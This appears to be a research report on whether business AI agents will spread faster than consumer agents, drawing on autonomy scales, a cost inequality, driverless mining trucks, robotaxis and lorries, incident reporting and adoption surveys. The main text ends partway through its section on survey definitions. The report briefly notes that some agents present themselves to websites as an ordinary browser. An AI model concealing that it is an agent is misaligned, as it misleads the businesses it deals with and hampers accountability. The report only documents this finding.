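# Why businesses may deploy AI agents faster than consumers, and what that means for oversight

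## What counts as a business agent and a consumer agent

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that software equips with tools and runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts, observes the result and continues. Tools are functions it can call, for instance to search a database, send an email or make a payment. A business agent is one an organisation deploys in its own work, its customer service or its dealings with other firms. A consumer agent is one a person uses for personal purposes, such as managing the family calendar. Some people expect agents to spread through businesses before households, much as driverless trucks spread through mines before driverless cars reached private owners.

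*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI defines an agent by delegation (the system accomplishes tasks independently on someone's behalf), while Anthropic defines it by control (the model directs its own process and tool use). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government funded, uses the loop as its test, which is the easiest of the three to apply. A chatbot that answers a single question fails this test, as does a script that runs the same steps in the same order every day.

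### One invoice, step by step

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that processes suppliers' invoices inside Business Central, Microsoft's business-management software. The agent monitors a mailbox for invoices sent as PDFs. It imports each email, and an employee, whom Microsoft calls the agent supervisor, looks over the email and its attachment. The agent then uses a text-recognition tool to extract the supplier's details, the amounts and the line items.

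The agent searches the company's records for a matching supplier, and the result determines its next step. If it finds a match with confidence, it proposes an account for each invoice line. If it finds none, it stops and asks the supervisor, who can tell it to create a new supplier. The agent then fills in the supplier's record but leaves it blocked, so no invoice goes through until a person has approved the supplier. Once someone lifts the block, the agent tries the match again, succeeds and drafts the invoice for review.

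Ordinary accounting software could do much of this with fixed rules, but Microsoft's engineers did not hard-code the agent's steps. The model reads the captions and tooltips on each screen and chooses a field or button as a clerk would. If the software rejects an entry, the agent can run a minimal version of the loop by reading the error message and trying a corrected entry.

The agent also works within limits described in Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*. It produces drafts and never posts an invoice without a person's explicit approval. Administrators decide what it can see and change, users can stop a task midway, and the agent has its own user identity, so the records show which actions it took. But it does not match invoices against purchase orders or look for anomalies, so the supervisor has to catch the mistake if a known supplier bills for goods that nobody ordered.

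### How much the agent does alone

Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts it into five levels, each named for the role left to the user.

At level 1, the user, here a clerk, is an operator who does the job and uses the agent for part of it, such as reading the figures off a PDF. At level 2, the clerk is a collaborator who divides the work with the agent and can edit the plan or take over any step. At level 3, the clerk is a consultant. The agent runs the job and asks for the clerk's knowledge and preferences, and the clerk can pause it and request changes but may not be able to take over. At level 4, the clerk is an approver. The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached an action that requires sign-off. At level 5, the clerk is an observer.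 The agent does everything, including payment, and the clerk can read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

Microsoft's invoice agent, which the company calls autonomous, is closest to the approver level, although its supervisor can rewrite the draft as well as approve it.

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weak one run alone on a narrow job. They also separate autonomy from agency, which, as they use the term, depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only call a calculator may run unattended all day and do little damage. An agent's level of autonomy alone therefore doesn't measure how much harm it could cause.

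The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to rate the risk of agents that companies build for themselves. It traces the levels back to earlier engineering scales, including a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and the levels of driving automation.

A product seldom has just one level, so it makes more sense to assign a level to a particular deployment than to a brand name. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It found that a single chat product could operate at level 1 in ordinary conversation and somewhere between levels 3 and 5 in its research mode. Platforms on which businesses build agents operated at levels 1 or 2 while someone was designing the agent, and often at levels 3 to 5 afterwards, when an incoming email or a database change could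 trigger the agent with no one present.

### Five kinds of deployment

Every deployment involves four roles. The provider is the company that supplies the underlying model or the finished agent. The deployer is the organisation or person who puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, which can be another AI agent. A third party is someone the agent affects who neither deployed it nor contracted with its provider. *Recital 13* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, acknowledges that the use of a system may affect persons other than its deployer.

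| Deployment | Provider | Deployer | User | Possible third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's tool, e.g. a coding agent | Anthropic or OpenAI, for instance | The employer | The employee | Colleagues who share the files; people who later rely on the software |
| Back-office agent, e.g. invoice processing | Microsoft, in the example above | The company that receives the invoices | Accounts staff, who also supervise | Suppliers who are waiting for payment |
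| Customer-facing agent, e.g. refunds | A model company, often with a specialist agent supplier | The retailer | The customer | The customer again; anyone whose data the request involves |
| Agent dealing with another firm's agent, e.g. purchasing | One on each side, possibly the same company | Each firm, for its own agent | Staff who set the task; the other firm's agent when it makes a request | Each firm, in relation to the other's agent; their customers |
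| Consumer agent, e.g. groceries and bills | Meta or OpenAI, for instance | A private person | The same person | Family members; shops and billing departments |

The customer appears twice in the refund example because a shopper usually has a contract with the retailer but not with the company that supplied the agent.

An employee's tool and a back-office agent can use the same model. With the tool, a person starts each task and waits for the result. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in 2026 and found firms using such agents where staff can review the output or, for code, where software can test it. A back-office agent starts when an event occurs, such as an email arriving, and a person may get involved only at the end.

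A customer-facing agent is a business agent, even though it talks to consumers. Examples in the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) include handling queries, processing refunds and recommending products. Reid and colleagues found firms restricting these agents tightly because they feared reputational damage and sometimes because of regulation. A typical agent follows a handbook of standard procedures and refuses to answer when it can't find a relevant source.

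Two companies may already share responsibility for how such an agent behaves. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent that a business sets up on a supplier's platform as a joint product, because the supplier cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use it and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. When two firms' agents deal with each other, there are two such partnerships, and neither firm has access to the other's system. The firms may be bound by a contract or a marketplace's rules, or they may have no binding rules in common.

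Consumer agents now carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work*, describes friends whose households rely on Meta Muse, OpenAI Dots and Grok Bot to manage calendars, order groceries and negotiate bills in the background. One person chooses such an agent, gives it permissions, uses it and is the only one in a position to supervise it.

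### Where the border blurs

EU law distinguishes business use from consumer use by purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". A private consumer is therefore not a deployer under the law, even though they deploy the agent in the everyday sense.

A self-employed plumber may use the same agent as a business and as a consumer. She is a deployer under the EU AI Act when it chases a late payment, but not when it books her child's dental appointment. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a study of the Act's definitions, treats the exclusion of private use as one of the boundaries that need particular attention, and mixed use like hers is an obvious reason. Her business also has no IT department or accounts team, so she alone supervises the agent.

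Larger employers face a different problem when employees use AI tools at work without approval. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls this "shadow AI" and regards it as a form of shadow IT, the older practice of using unapproved software at work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the agency attributes it to staff adopting new services faster than employers can assess them and offer alternatives. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports from the same agency's briefing that weak policy does not stop people from using AI and can lead them to unapproved tools.

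Unsanctioned use fits neither definition, because the organisation has not deployed the agent and the purpose is not personal. In practice the employee is the deployer, having set the permissions, but the data at stake belong to the company or its customers. Lorica reports hearing from people who rely on household agents that they now use similar ones through their work accounts. Those would count as consumer agents if classified by product and as business agents if classified by task.

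The two kinds of agent also interact directly. Reid and colleagues observe that consumer agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. A retailer that built its refund agent to answer people's questions may instead receive questions from another company's agent. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they studied presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so the retailer may not know it is dealing with an agent. The shopper then deploys one agent and is a customer of the other, and no single party governs the whole exchange.

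### What "faster" means

The forecast is that in a given market and period, business agents will advance sooner than consumer agents on some measure. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority came close to this forecast in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which describes a "staged transition". As of March 2026, the regulator saw businesses already using agents in bounded settings such as customer service and IT operations, but considered fully autonomous personal agents a distant and uncertain prospect. This compares closely controlled business agents with consumer agents that have no controls at all, so it does not show which side is ahead at the same level of autonomy. Lorica's households, nine months later, are only anecdotal evidence, but they suggest that consumers need not wait for full autonomy before handing over chores.

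Deployment can be measured in at least four ways, and the choice can change whether businesses or consumers are ahead. The first is the number of users. A popular consumer app can add a user in every household, while a company's invoice agent may have only two users, both supervisors.

Counting completed tasks may reverse the order. Microsoft caps its agent at 500 invoices a day, and one installation running at that cap would complete more tasks in a day than a household agent that orders groceries once a week would complete in nine years. But an invoice and a grocery order are not equal units of work, which makes the counts hard to compare. Revenue is a separate measure. Microsoft charges for its invoice agent by consumption, so spending rises with use, while a consumer agent included free in an existing app could have many users but bring in little revenue.

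Of the four, autonomy granted is the hardest to judge. The customer-facing agents that Reid and colleagues describe are less flexible so that they are easier to control, while OpenClaw and Hermes, two agents that consumers have adopted, pursue open-ended requests with considerable freedom. Staufer and colleagues placed browser agents, which carry out errands on websites, at autonomy levels 4 and 5, but they also found business agents running at level 5 once deployed. Businesses could have agents do more work even if consumers give theirs more freedom.

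The answer matters because the two settings offer different protection. An invoice agent like Microsoft's has a designated supervisor, permissions that an administrator controls and a timeline of every step. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers approve their own use, without first having to satisfy a risk or compliance department. The Competition and Markets Authority tells British firms that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. It is less clear who should bear the loss when a private person's agent misleads a shop or signs its owner up to a bad contract. A company may also have logs and someone whose job is to read them, which would help it report failures that a household may never notice. The duties that the EU's AI Act places on deployers do not extend to private use. Safeguards designed for workplaces will hold up well if the forecast is right about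 the measures that matter for safety, most importantly autonomy. If it is right only about spending, those safeguards could miss the agents that the fewest people are watching.

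## Weighing the reasons businesses may adopt first, and the precedent of mining and freight

Businesses may adopt agents before consumers partly because they have more work to automate. A company that handles thousands of invoices a month can justify spending weeks setting up an agent, while a household with a dozen bills can't. Companies also control the setting in which an agent works. They can give it access to only one database, keep a form's layout the same from month to month, and block any payment above a set sum. Much office work can be checked, since an invoice has to match the supplier's record and code has to pass its tests. Companies also employ people to catch mistakes, which may help explain why teams tend to deploy agents internally first.

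Households have less to check an agent's work against. A family can tell that an agent booked the wrong week, but it is harder to tell that the agent overpaid. The person who would have to notice has usually handed over the chore to stop thinking about it.

The case against businesses adopting first rests mainly on approvals, old software and regulation rather than on how well agents work. Before an agent touches customer data, an employer may need approval from its security, legal and purchasing departments. Its accounts may sit in old software that an agent can't use until someone builds and tests a connection. A bank or a hospital may also have to satisfy a regulator that the new process complies. Consumers face none of these steps, and can get an agent through an update to a phone or an app that already holds their email, calendar and payment card. Employees' unsanctioned use of AI suggests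 that procedure holds firms back more than any lack of interest.

### When an agent pays for itself

These arguments concern different quantities, and one inequality can hold most of them. Over a year, adoption pays when

N[pV − (1 − p)L − rC] > F

N is the number of tasks a year, and p is the share that are correct after any review. V is the value of a success, and L is the average loss from a failure. People review a share r of the tasks, at a cost of C each. F is the yearly fixed cost of having the agent, including the subscription, integration work and approvals. The bracket is the average gain per task, so the left side is the yearly gain from the agent before fixed costs.

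The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody measured them, and they serve only to show how the terms interact.

| | Firm | Household | Household with a bundled, low-stakes agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year (N) | 50,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Success rate after review (p) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Value of a success (V) | $4 | $8 | $8 |
| Loss per failure (L) | $20 | $60 | $10 |
| Share reviewed (r) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
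| Cost per review (C) | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Fixed cost (F) | $60,000 | $240 | $0 |
| Gain per task | $2.88 | $0.20 | $5.20 |
| Yearly gain before fixed cost | $144,000 | $8 | $208 |
| Yearly gain after fixed cost | $84,000 | −$232 | $208 |

Each task earns the firm $3.88 on average (0.97 × $4). Subtracting $0.60 for failures and $0.40 for reviews leaves $2.88, or $144,000 over 50,000 tasks, which is well above the fixed cost. The household's tasks are worth twice as much each, but failures cost an average of $6 per task and reviews another $1, so almost nothing is left to cover a $240 subscription.

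In the last column, the agent comes free with a phone and does only tasks where mistakes are cheap to fix, such as filling a shopping basket that its owner can still change. The household now gains $208 a year instead of losing money. Dropping the fixed cost matters more than making failures cheaper, and can be enough by itself to make the agent worthwhile. With F at zero and L still at $60, the household gains $8 a year, whereas with L at $10 and the subscription still in place, it loses $32.

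The firm's advantage depends on its size, reliability and fixed cost, and a business has no guarantee of favourable values for any of them. The firm needs about 20,800 tasks a year to break even, so a small company with 5,000 invoices would lose $45,600. The large firm would exactly break even if its success rate fell to the household's 90%, and it would lose money if approvals and integration pushed its fixed cost above $144,000. The self-employed plumber, with her few invoices a week, is closer to the household than to the large firm.

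At these prices, checking every task instead of one in five would cost the firm another $80,000 a year and save only $36,000, even if the extra checks caught every remaining error. A firm may therefore have good financial reasons not to use the staff it has to catch errors, at least while the average failure costs it $20.

The inequality leaves out harm to others and delays in adoption. L covers only the adopter's losses, so an agent that harms other people can still look profitable. A business may wait a year for approval to use an agent that would be profitable from the first day, while a household that gains far less starts the same evening. The history of driverless machines shows how much these omissions matter, and which of the reasons for a business lead have mattered in practice.

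### Driverless trucks in mines

Work on driverless haul trucks for surface mines began in the mid-1990s, and the first commercial deployments came in 2008, in Chile and Australia, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a review for the American institute for occupational safety. Komatsu (2026), the Japanese equipment maker, also dates its commercial start to 2008. Its rival Caterpillar followed with six commercial trucks in 2013, according to Koenig in *Autonomous technology well established in mining, agriculture*. Komatsu reports that in April 2026 it commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class, which carries 290 tonnes, at a gold mine in Nevada.

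Haight and Burgess-Limerick report 1,070 trucks worldwide from all makers in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cite a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. Komatsu's figure counts all trucks commissioned since 2008, some of which may have been retired, so it doesn't show how many are operating today, but it makes the forecast plausible. Even with a long head start, mining companies took 14 years to put the first thousand or so trucks to work.

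Mines adopted driverless trucks early largely because of their sites. In *Don't Worry, Waymo, You Can Still Catch Up*, Pethe, an automation consultant, writes that haul roads in the Pilbara, the iron-ore region of Western Australia, are private and fenced, with maps accurate to the centimetre. Pethe argues that four conditions decide where driverless machines spread first: the operating environment, who is liable, the economics of each unit of work, and accumulated experience. All four favoured mines. The company that runs the trucks is often also the customer, and workplace-safety law already makes it responsible for what happens on its site. Robotics and Automation News adds that company boards could approve driverless trucks on private land without waiting for legislators or the public. The approval process therefore favoured mines, although it counts against businesses in the case of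 office software.

The sums were also large. Pitts, writing in the mining trade press, gives the example of a mine that moves 90 million tonnes a year and saves 50 cents a tonne. It would recover a $100 million investment in about 2.2 years, before accounting for financing, tax and a slow start. This example resembles the firm's column of the table, but with a much larger N and a modest gain per unit. Pitts warns that mines with short hauls, bad roads or many ordinary vehicles in the way gain less, and that most smaller mines are still assessing the technology or running pilots.

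Some projects failed because of fixed costs. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited a mine that gave up on partly automated underground loaders because its spiral ramps were too tight. Human drivers would force the turn, sometimes scraping the wall, but the automated machines stopped. Northparkes, an Australian mine, succeeded only on its third attempt. Production usually fell during the changeover, and people at the sites thought such projects needed firm support from senior management. Automated excavators have made little progress because mining companies judged that the cost and risk outweighed the benefit.

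Mines with driverless trucks still employ many people to work with and around them. Supervisors in a control room assign routes and watch the fleet. Drivers of water carts, graders and pickups work in the same zone as the trucks, with a cab screen that shows each truck's intended path. Technicians maintain the sensors, software and networks. Pitts's conditions for safety include training for all these groups and rules for entering the zone and recovering a stopped truck.

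Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents involving automated equipment in the Western Australian regulator's database for January 2010 to May 2021, 53 of them with haul trucks. In the most common kind, a vehicle with a human driver entered a truck's path. This happened 18 times, and seven of those incidents ended in a collision. In another ten, trucks lost traction, mostly on wet roads, and in two of those cases one driverless truck hit another.

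A collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine in 2014 shows how such a failure can start far from the truck. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state workplace-safety regulator WorkSafe WA, describes how a control-room operator directed a truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know that the truck would turn. The truck's sensors detected the water cart, but the truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and could not stop in time. The mine's process for planning roads and telling people about them had failed.

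Stoppages could also be dangerous. In December 2019, a communications trailer broke down and two driverless trucks halted, as intended. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, two operators then went to drive them away manually. When staff switched off equipment on the site's light vehicles that kept driverless trucks at a distance, the trucks started driving themselves again while the operators were climbing aboard. One operator braked from inside the cab and the other stepped clear. Haight and Burgess-Limerick stress that the trucks behaved exactly as designed. The people nearby did not understand which mode the trucks were in and did not notice the trucks' indicator lights.

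Mining companies report fewer incidents with driverless trucks. At Jimblebar, the rate of truck incidents fell from 590 per million hours to 51 between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, as the mine went driverless. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites, against 2.76 at the others. Its driverless sites are mostly in Australia, where other practices may also differ, but location alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The regulator's 61 cases do not show whether driverless trucks made mines safer or more dangerous, because the database does not record how many hours the trucks worked.

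The mines give weaker support to the idea that staff will catch a machine's mistakes. In May 2019 a trainee at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales was supervising three partly automated bulldozers from a remote station. While the trainee looked for a fault in one, another reversed into an occupied excavator and kept pushing for about 14 seconds, until it lost traction and its control system stopped it. The excavator's driver was unhurt. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that the relevant camera views were in a small panel at the side of the trainee's screen. In terms of the inequality, the mine was paying for supervision that did little to raise p when the bulldozer hit the excavator.

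### Freight came after robotaxis

Long-distance freight has most of the features that made mining attractive to automate. The customers are businesses, the routes repeat, drivers are scarce, and it is easy to check whether a load arrived. If business demand determined which vehicles became driverless first, driverless lorries should have reached public roads before driverless taxis.

Driverless lorries came more than four years after robotaxis. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Aurora, the leading American developer of driverless lorries, began commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) counts driverless miles from April of that year. By autumn Aurora had five driverless lorries and hoped to have ten by the end of the year, according to Transport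 Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

Aurora has grown since, though from a very small base. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, reports 440,000 miles by June 2026, ten driverless routes across the southern United States, and an agreement by the freight carrier Hirschbach to buy 500 vehicles. "Driverless" trucks had been carrying a "partner-requested observer" in the cab, but Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) said that the company's next trucks would run without one. Aurora (2026) announced with its second-quarter results that these trucks were on the road. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to be building them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, though a production target is little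 guide to how many trucks will carry freight with nobody in the cab.

Other developers are further behind. In September 2026, Kodiak's highway lorries still carried a safety observer, whom the company planned to remove by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*). On 1 December it was still nearing its driverless highway debut (Fisher, 2026, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*). In Texas, where much of the testing takes place, only some autonomous lorries run without a backup driver (Mogg, 2026, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*). California did not issue its first permits to test autonomous lorries until August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

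Robotaxis meanwhile became ordinary in several American cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Pethe puts Waymo's total at close to 200 million miles, roughly 450 times Aurora's. Herger (2026), in *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*, writes that robotaxis no longer surprise anyone, while a driverless lorry is still a rarity.

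Freight therefore fits the precedent badly. It has the same customers and economic logic as mining, yet it came after a service for private passengers. Only mining supports using "trucks before cars" as a reason to expect business agents before consumer agents.

Paxton's explanation is based on how much harm a failure can do. A loaded lorry at highway speed needs far more room to stop than a car on a city street. When it breaks down, it can block several lanes, and American rules require someone to set out warning devices such as flares. A lorry with nobody aboard can't do that, so Aurora had to develop a substitute with warning lights. These risks make L in the inequality very large, and a high volume of freight doesn't compensate, because each extra journey brings another chance of disaster. Mine trucks are even heavier, but the fence around the mine keeps most people away from them.

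Pethe and Paxton disagree somewhat about what held driverless vehicles back. Pethe denies that AI capability is the limiting factor and points to the four conditions. Paxton describes formidable technical problems that many companies failed to solve, including Starsky Robotics, Locomation and Embark. The two accounts can be reconciled because the setting determines how capable the machine has to be. Kodiak tried two settings, both with business customers. It turned from highways to hauling sand for oil producers in confined areas and built a fleet of about 35 trucks there by 2025, while its highway vehicles kept their observers. Waymo's choice also suggests that the type of customer doesn't explain the difference, since it worked on both lorries and taxis but kept only the taxis.

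Robotaxis also expanded before anyone had shown they were profitable. Pethe describes the economics of each ride as unsettled, and Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. An operator with patient investors can absorb such costs for years. Providers of AI agents can do the same when they include an agent free in an app, in which case the user's F is zero because someone else pays it.

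### Business customers and professional fleets

The claim that businesses adopt first can mean two things: that business customers get the technology first, or that it first appears in professionally run fleets, where an organisation maintains the machines, monitors them and can withdraw them all at once. Mines fitted both claims, so they cannot be used to test one against the other. Robotaxis can, because companies own the fleets but the customers are private passengers.

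| Machine | Customer | Who runs the machines | Start of commercial use without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Household | The same household | 2002 (the Roomba) |
| Mine haul truck | Mining company | Usually the same mining company | 2008 |
| Robotaxi | Private passenger | A specialist company such as Waymo | 2020 |
| Highway lorry | Carrier or shipper | Developer or carrier | 2025 |

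Professionally run fleets have adopted driverless vehicles first. Mine trucks, robotaxis and lorries have all gone into service without drivers, while private owners still mostly have cars that require their attention. This pattern fits the evidence better than the claim that business customers come first, which does not hold on public roads. Paxton remarks that Tesla can sell self-driving features to the public relatively easily because a human in the car takes responsibility. Private owners therefore received a good deal of automation early, provided they supervised it. A consumer agent that asks before each purchase relies on its user's supervision in much the same way.

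Around 2017, Herman Herman, director of the National Robotics Engineering Center at Carnegie Mellon University, told Koenig that self-driving technology would take off in many industrial applications before it became widespread among consumers. People now make nearly the same forecast about AI agents. Herman was right about mines, where adoption was already under way, but highway freight did not follow.

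Household robot vacuums are an exception even to the better rule. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002, six years before Komatsu's commercial start, and sold millions to people with no control room, training or map of the site. The L term explains why, since a robot vacuum that fails misses a corner or gets stuck under a sofa, and its owner can pick it up. Professional operation was a way to make powerful machines acceptable, and robot vacuums could do too little harm to need it.

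Farms fit poorly with the other explanation, that closed sites come first. Fields are private and mostly empty, and farmers are business customers. Yet when Koenig wrote, John Deere's tractors still had operators on board, and a manager at the company said the technology was less of an obstacle than doing the whole job. Pethe reports that Deere has since automated tillage and hopes to make corn and soybean production fully autonomous by 2030. A haul truck repeats one cycle all year, whereas a farm has many different jobs, several of which last only a few weeks, so the fixed cost of automating each one is spread over a smaller N. Office work at many companies is closer to the farm's mix of jobs than to the haul truck's single cycle.

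Whether professionals operate an AI agent is a separate question from whether its customer is a business. A provider that runs a consumer agent on its own servers can watch for faults and withdraw a bad update, much as Waymo can recall its cars. A plumber who installs an agent on her laptop is a business customer, but she has no fleet manager to oversee it. If agents follow the robotaxi precedent, consumer agents that providers manage closely could spread as early as business agents. The adoption of robot vacuums suggests that households will also take up agents that nobody manages, provided that failures do little damage. An agent with access to a bank account does not meet that condition, even if it is casually added to a phone.

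Some business agents also take input from outside the company, which makes their conditions less like those of a closed mine. Microsoft's invoice agent drafts entries in a system that administrators control, which is reasonably close to a mine, but it gets its work from a mailbox that outsiders can send PDFs to. An agent that answers customers or deals with another firm's agent handles outside input constantly. The mining precedent is strongest for internal tasks with restricted permissions and known inputs. The more contact a deployment has with outsiders, the more its conditions resemble those of a public road.

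### How machine accidents get reported

Much of what is known about driverless trucks in mines comes from compulsory reports. Mine operators in Western Australia must notify the regulator, WorkSafe WA, of incidents that include collisions, rollovers and uncontrolled movements (*Reportable incidents*). WorkSafe WA then publishes short monthly summaries for the industry, such as *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025), covering causes, outcomes and preventive measures.

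Regulators investigate some cases more fully. After the two trucks moved while operators were boarding them, WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) advised mines to define the states in which a person may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also called for robust communication networks and for a risk assessment wherever staff can override safety controls. Other regulators also turn accidents into guidance. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Fact sheet* (2025) on collisions of autonomous equipment lists proximity detection and collision avoidance among its critical controls, and tells mines to treat the list as a minimum.

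WorkSafe WA's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia* (2025) is an approved code of practice, and inspectors may refer to it when they order a mine to improve its methods or stop an activity.

Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The requirement depends on whether the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so nobody has to decide first whether the automation was at fault. Under a 2025 revision, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill or hospitalize someone, and they report lesser crashes of driverless vehicles monthly. NHTSA publishes the data.

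The rule about fault matters because companies judge fault in their own favour. Pitts reports Komatsu's statement that its system has caused no injuries, and Pethe reports a similar statement from Caterpillar. Both may be correct. But when two driverless trucks collided at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in 2019, the company's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that some kind of communications error must have occurred. The regulator had a record of the collision regardless of who was right.

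General accident records are a poor way to find accidents involving automated machines. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the records of 91,957 incidents at American mines between 2010 and 2020 for signs of automation. They found 76 candidates, but none involved automated mining equipment. The reports were about things like a welder's self-darkening shield and automatic doors. American mines may have had few driverless machines in those years, but a text search could also easily miss an accident if the person reporting it didn't mention that a machine was driving itself.

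Software agents lack most of the features that make these arrangements work. A crash happens at a known time and place and leaves damage that outsiders can see. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, the payment appears as an ordinary entry in the accounts and may go unnoticed until an audit. There is also no general equivalent of the 30-second rule, because a payment or a deleted file may not show whether an agent or a person was responsible. The other party to a transaction may not know either, since some agents look like an ordinary browser.

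Deciding who should report a failure is also harder with AI agents. A mine or a robotaxi has one company responsible for it, but a failed refund may involve a retailer, the supplier of its agent and the provider of the model, each with part of the evidence. Some laws require reports about AI systems, but few of these requirements are triggered by an event as easy to identify as a collision.

Failure rates for AI agents are also missing, because no public body collects totals for the tasks they complete. California's utilities regulator collects comparable figures on Waymo's rides, and Rio Tinto counts truck hours, so readers can compare accidents with the amount of driving. Without such totals for agents, a hundred reported failures among business agents and ten among consumer agents could mean that business agents fail more often, that they do more work, or that companies notice more failures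 than consumers do.

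## Measuring which kind of agent is spreading faster

There are no public totals for AI agents, so any comparison has to combine surveys of executives, surveys of shoppers and the records of individual providers. These sources suggest that businesses spend more on agents than consumers do and probably use them for more work, but they don't show which group has more users. Many large companies give their agents less autonomy than households that have adopted agents do.

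### How many companies have agents

In a third-quarter survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 62% of companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue were "currently deploying or developing AI agents" (Blake, 2026, *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*). This is the highest recent figure for large companies, but the share with a working agent is probably lower, because a company that is still developing an agent may have none in use.

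KPMG described its earlier figures differently. Its *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) counts organisations that had deployed at least some agents, while its *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) refers to organisations using them.

| KPMG's US survey | Share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
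| First quarter 2025 | 11% | Have deployed at least some agents |
| Third quarter 2025 | 42% | Have deployed at least some agents |
| First quarter 2026 | 55% | Use agents |
| Second quarter 2026 | 53% | Use agents |
| Third quarter 2026 | 62% | Deploy or develop agents, as Blake reports it |

The second-quarter figure of 53% comes from 204 business leaders. In a random sample of that size, it would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the third-quarter sample was similar, the nine-point rise to 62% could be due to chance alone. The rise from 11% to 42% during 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

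Companies with $1 billion in revenue are also a tiny minority, and official statistics that cover more ordinary businesses give much lower figures. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 55% among those with 250 or more employees. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey, which includes very small firms, put AI use at about 18% at the end of 2025.

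Both official figures count firms that use AI of any kind, including those whose staff draft emails with a chatbot. Agents are a form of AI, so at most about a fifth of businesses in either survey had deployed one by then. At some other firms, employees will have used agents without approval, which a questionnaire sent to management is likely to miss.

The consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap between large and small organisations. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The inequality in the previous section would predict this gap, because a small firm has fewer tasks over which to spread the fixed cost. Rapid adoption of agents may therefore be limited to large businesses.

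### What counts as deployment

Adoption rates depend on whether they count companies that are experimenting with an agent, have deployed one somewhere or have scaled it across several departments. When KPMG surveyed asset managers and private equity firms in the second quarter of 2026, 19% were deploying agents, 52% were piloting them and 29% were exploring the possibility. A report could accurately give the adoption rate as 19% or, if it included pilots, 71%.

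McKinsey's 2025 survey found that 23% of respondents' organisations were scaling agents and another 39% were experimenting with them. The total, 62%, matches the figure KPMG reported a year later, but KPMG's figure covers a different population and a different stage of adoption.

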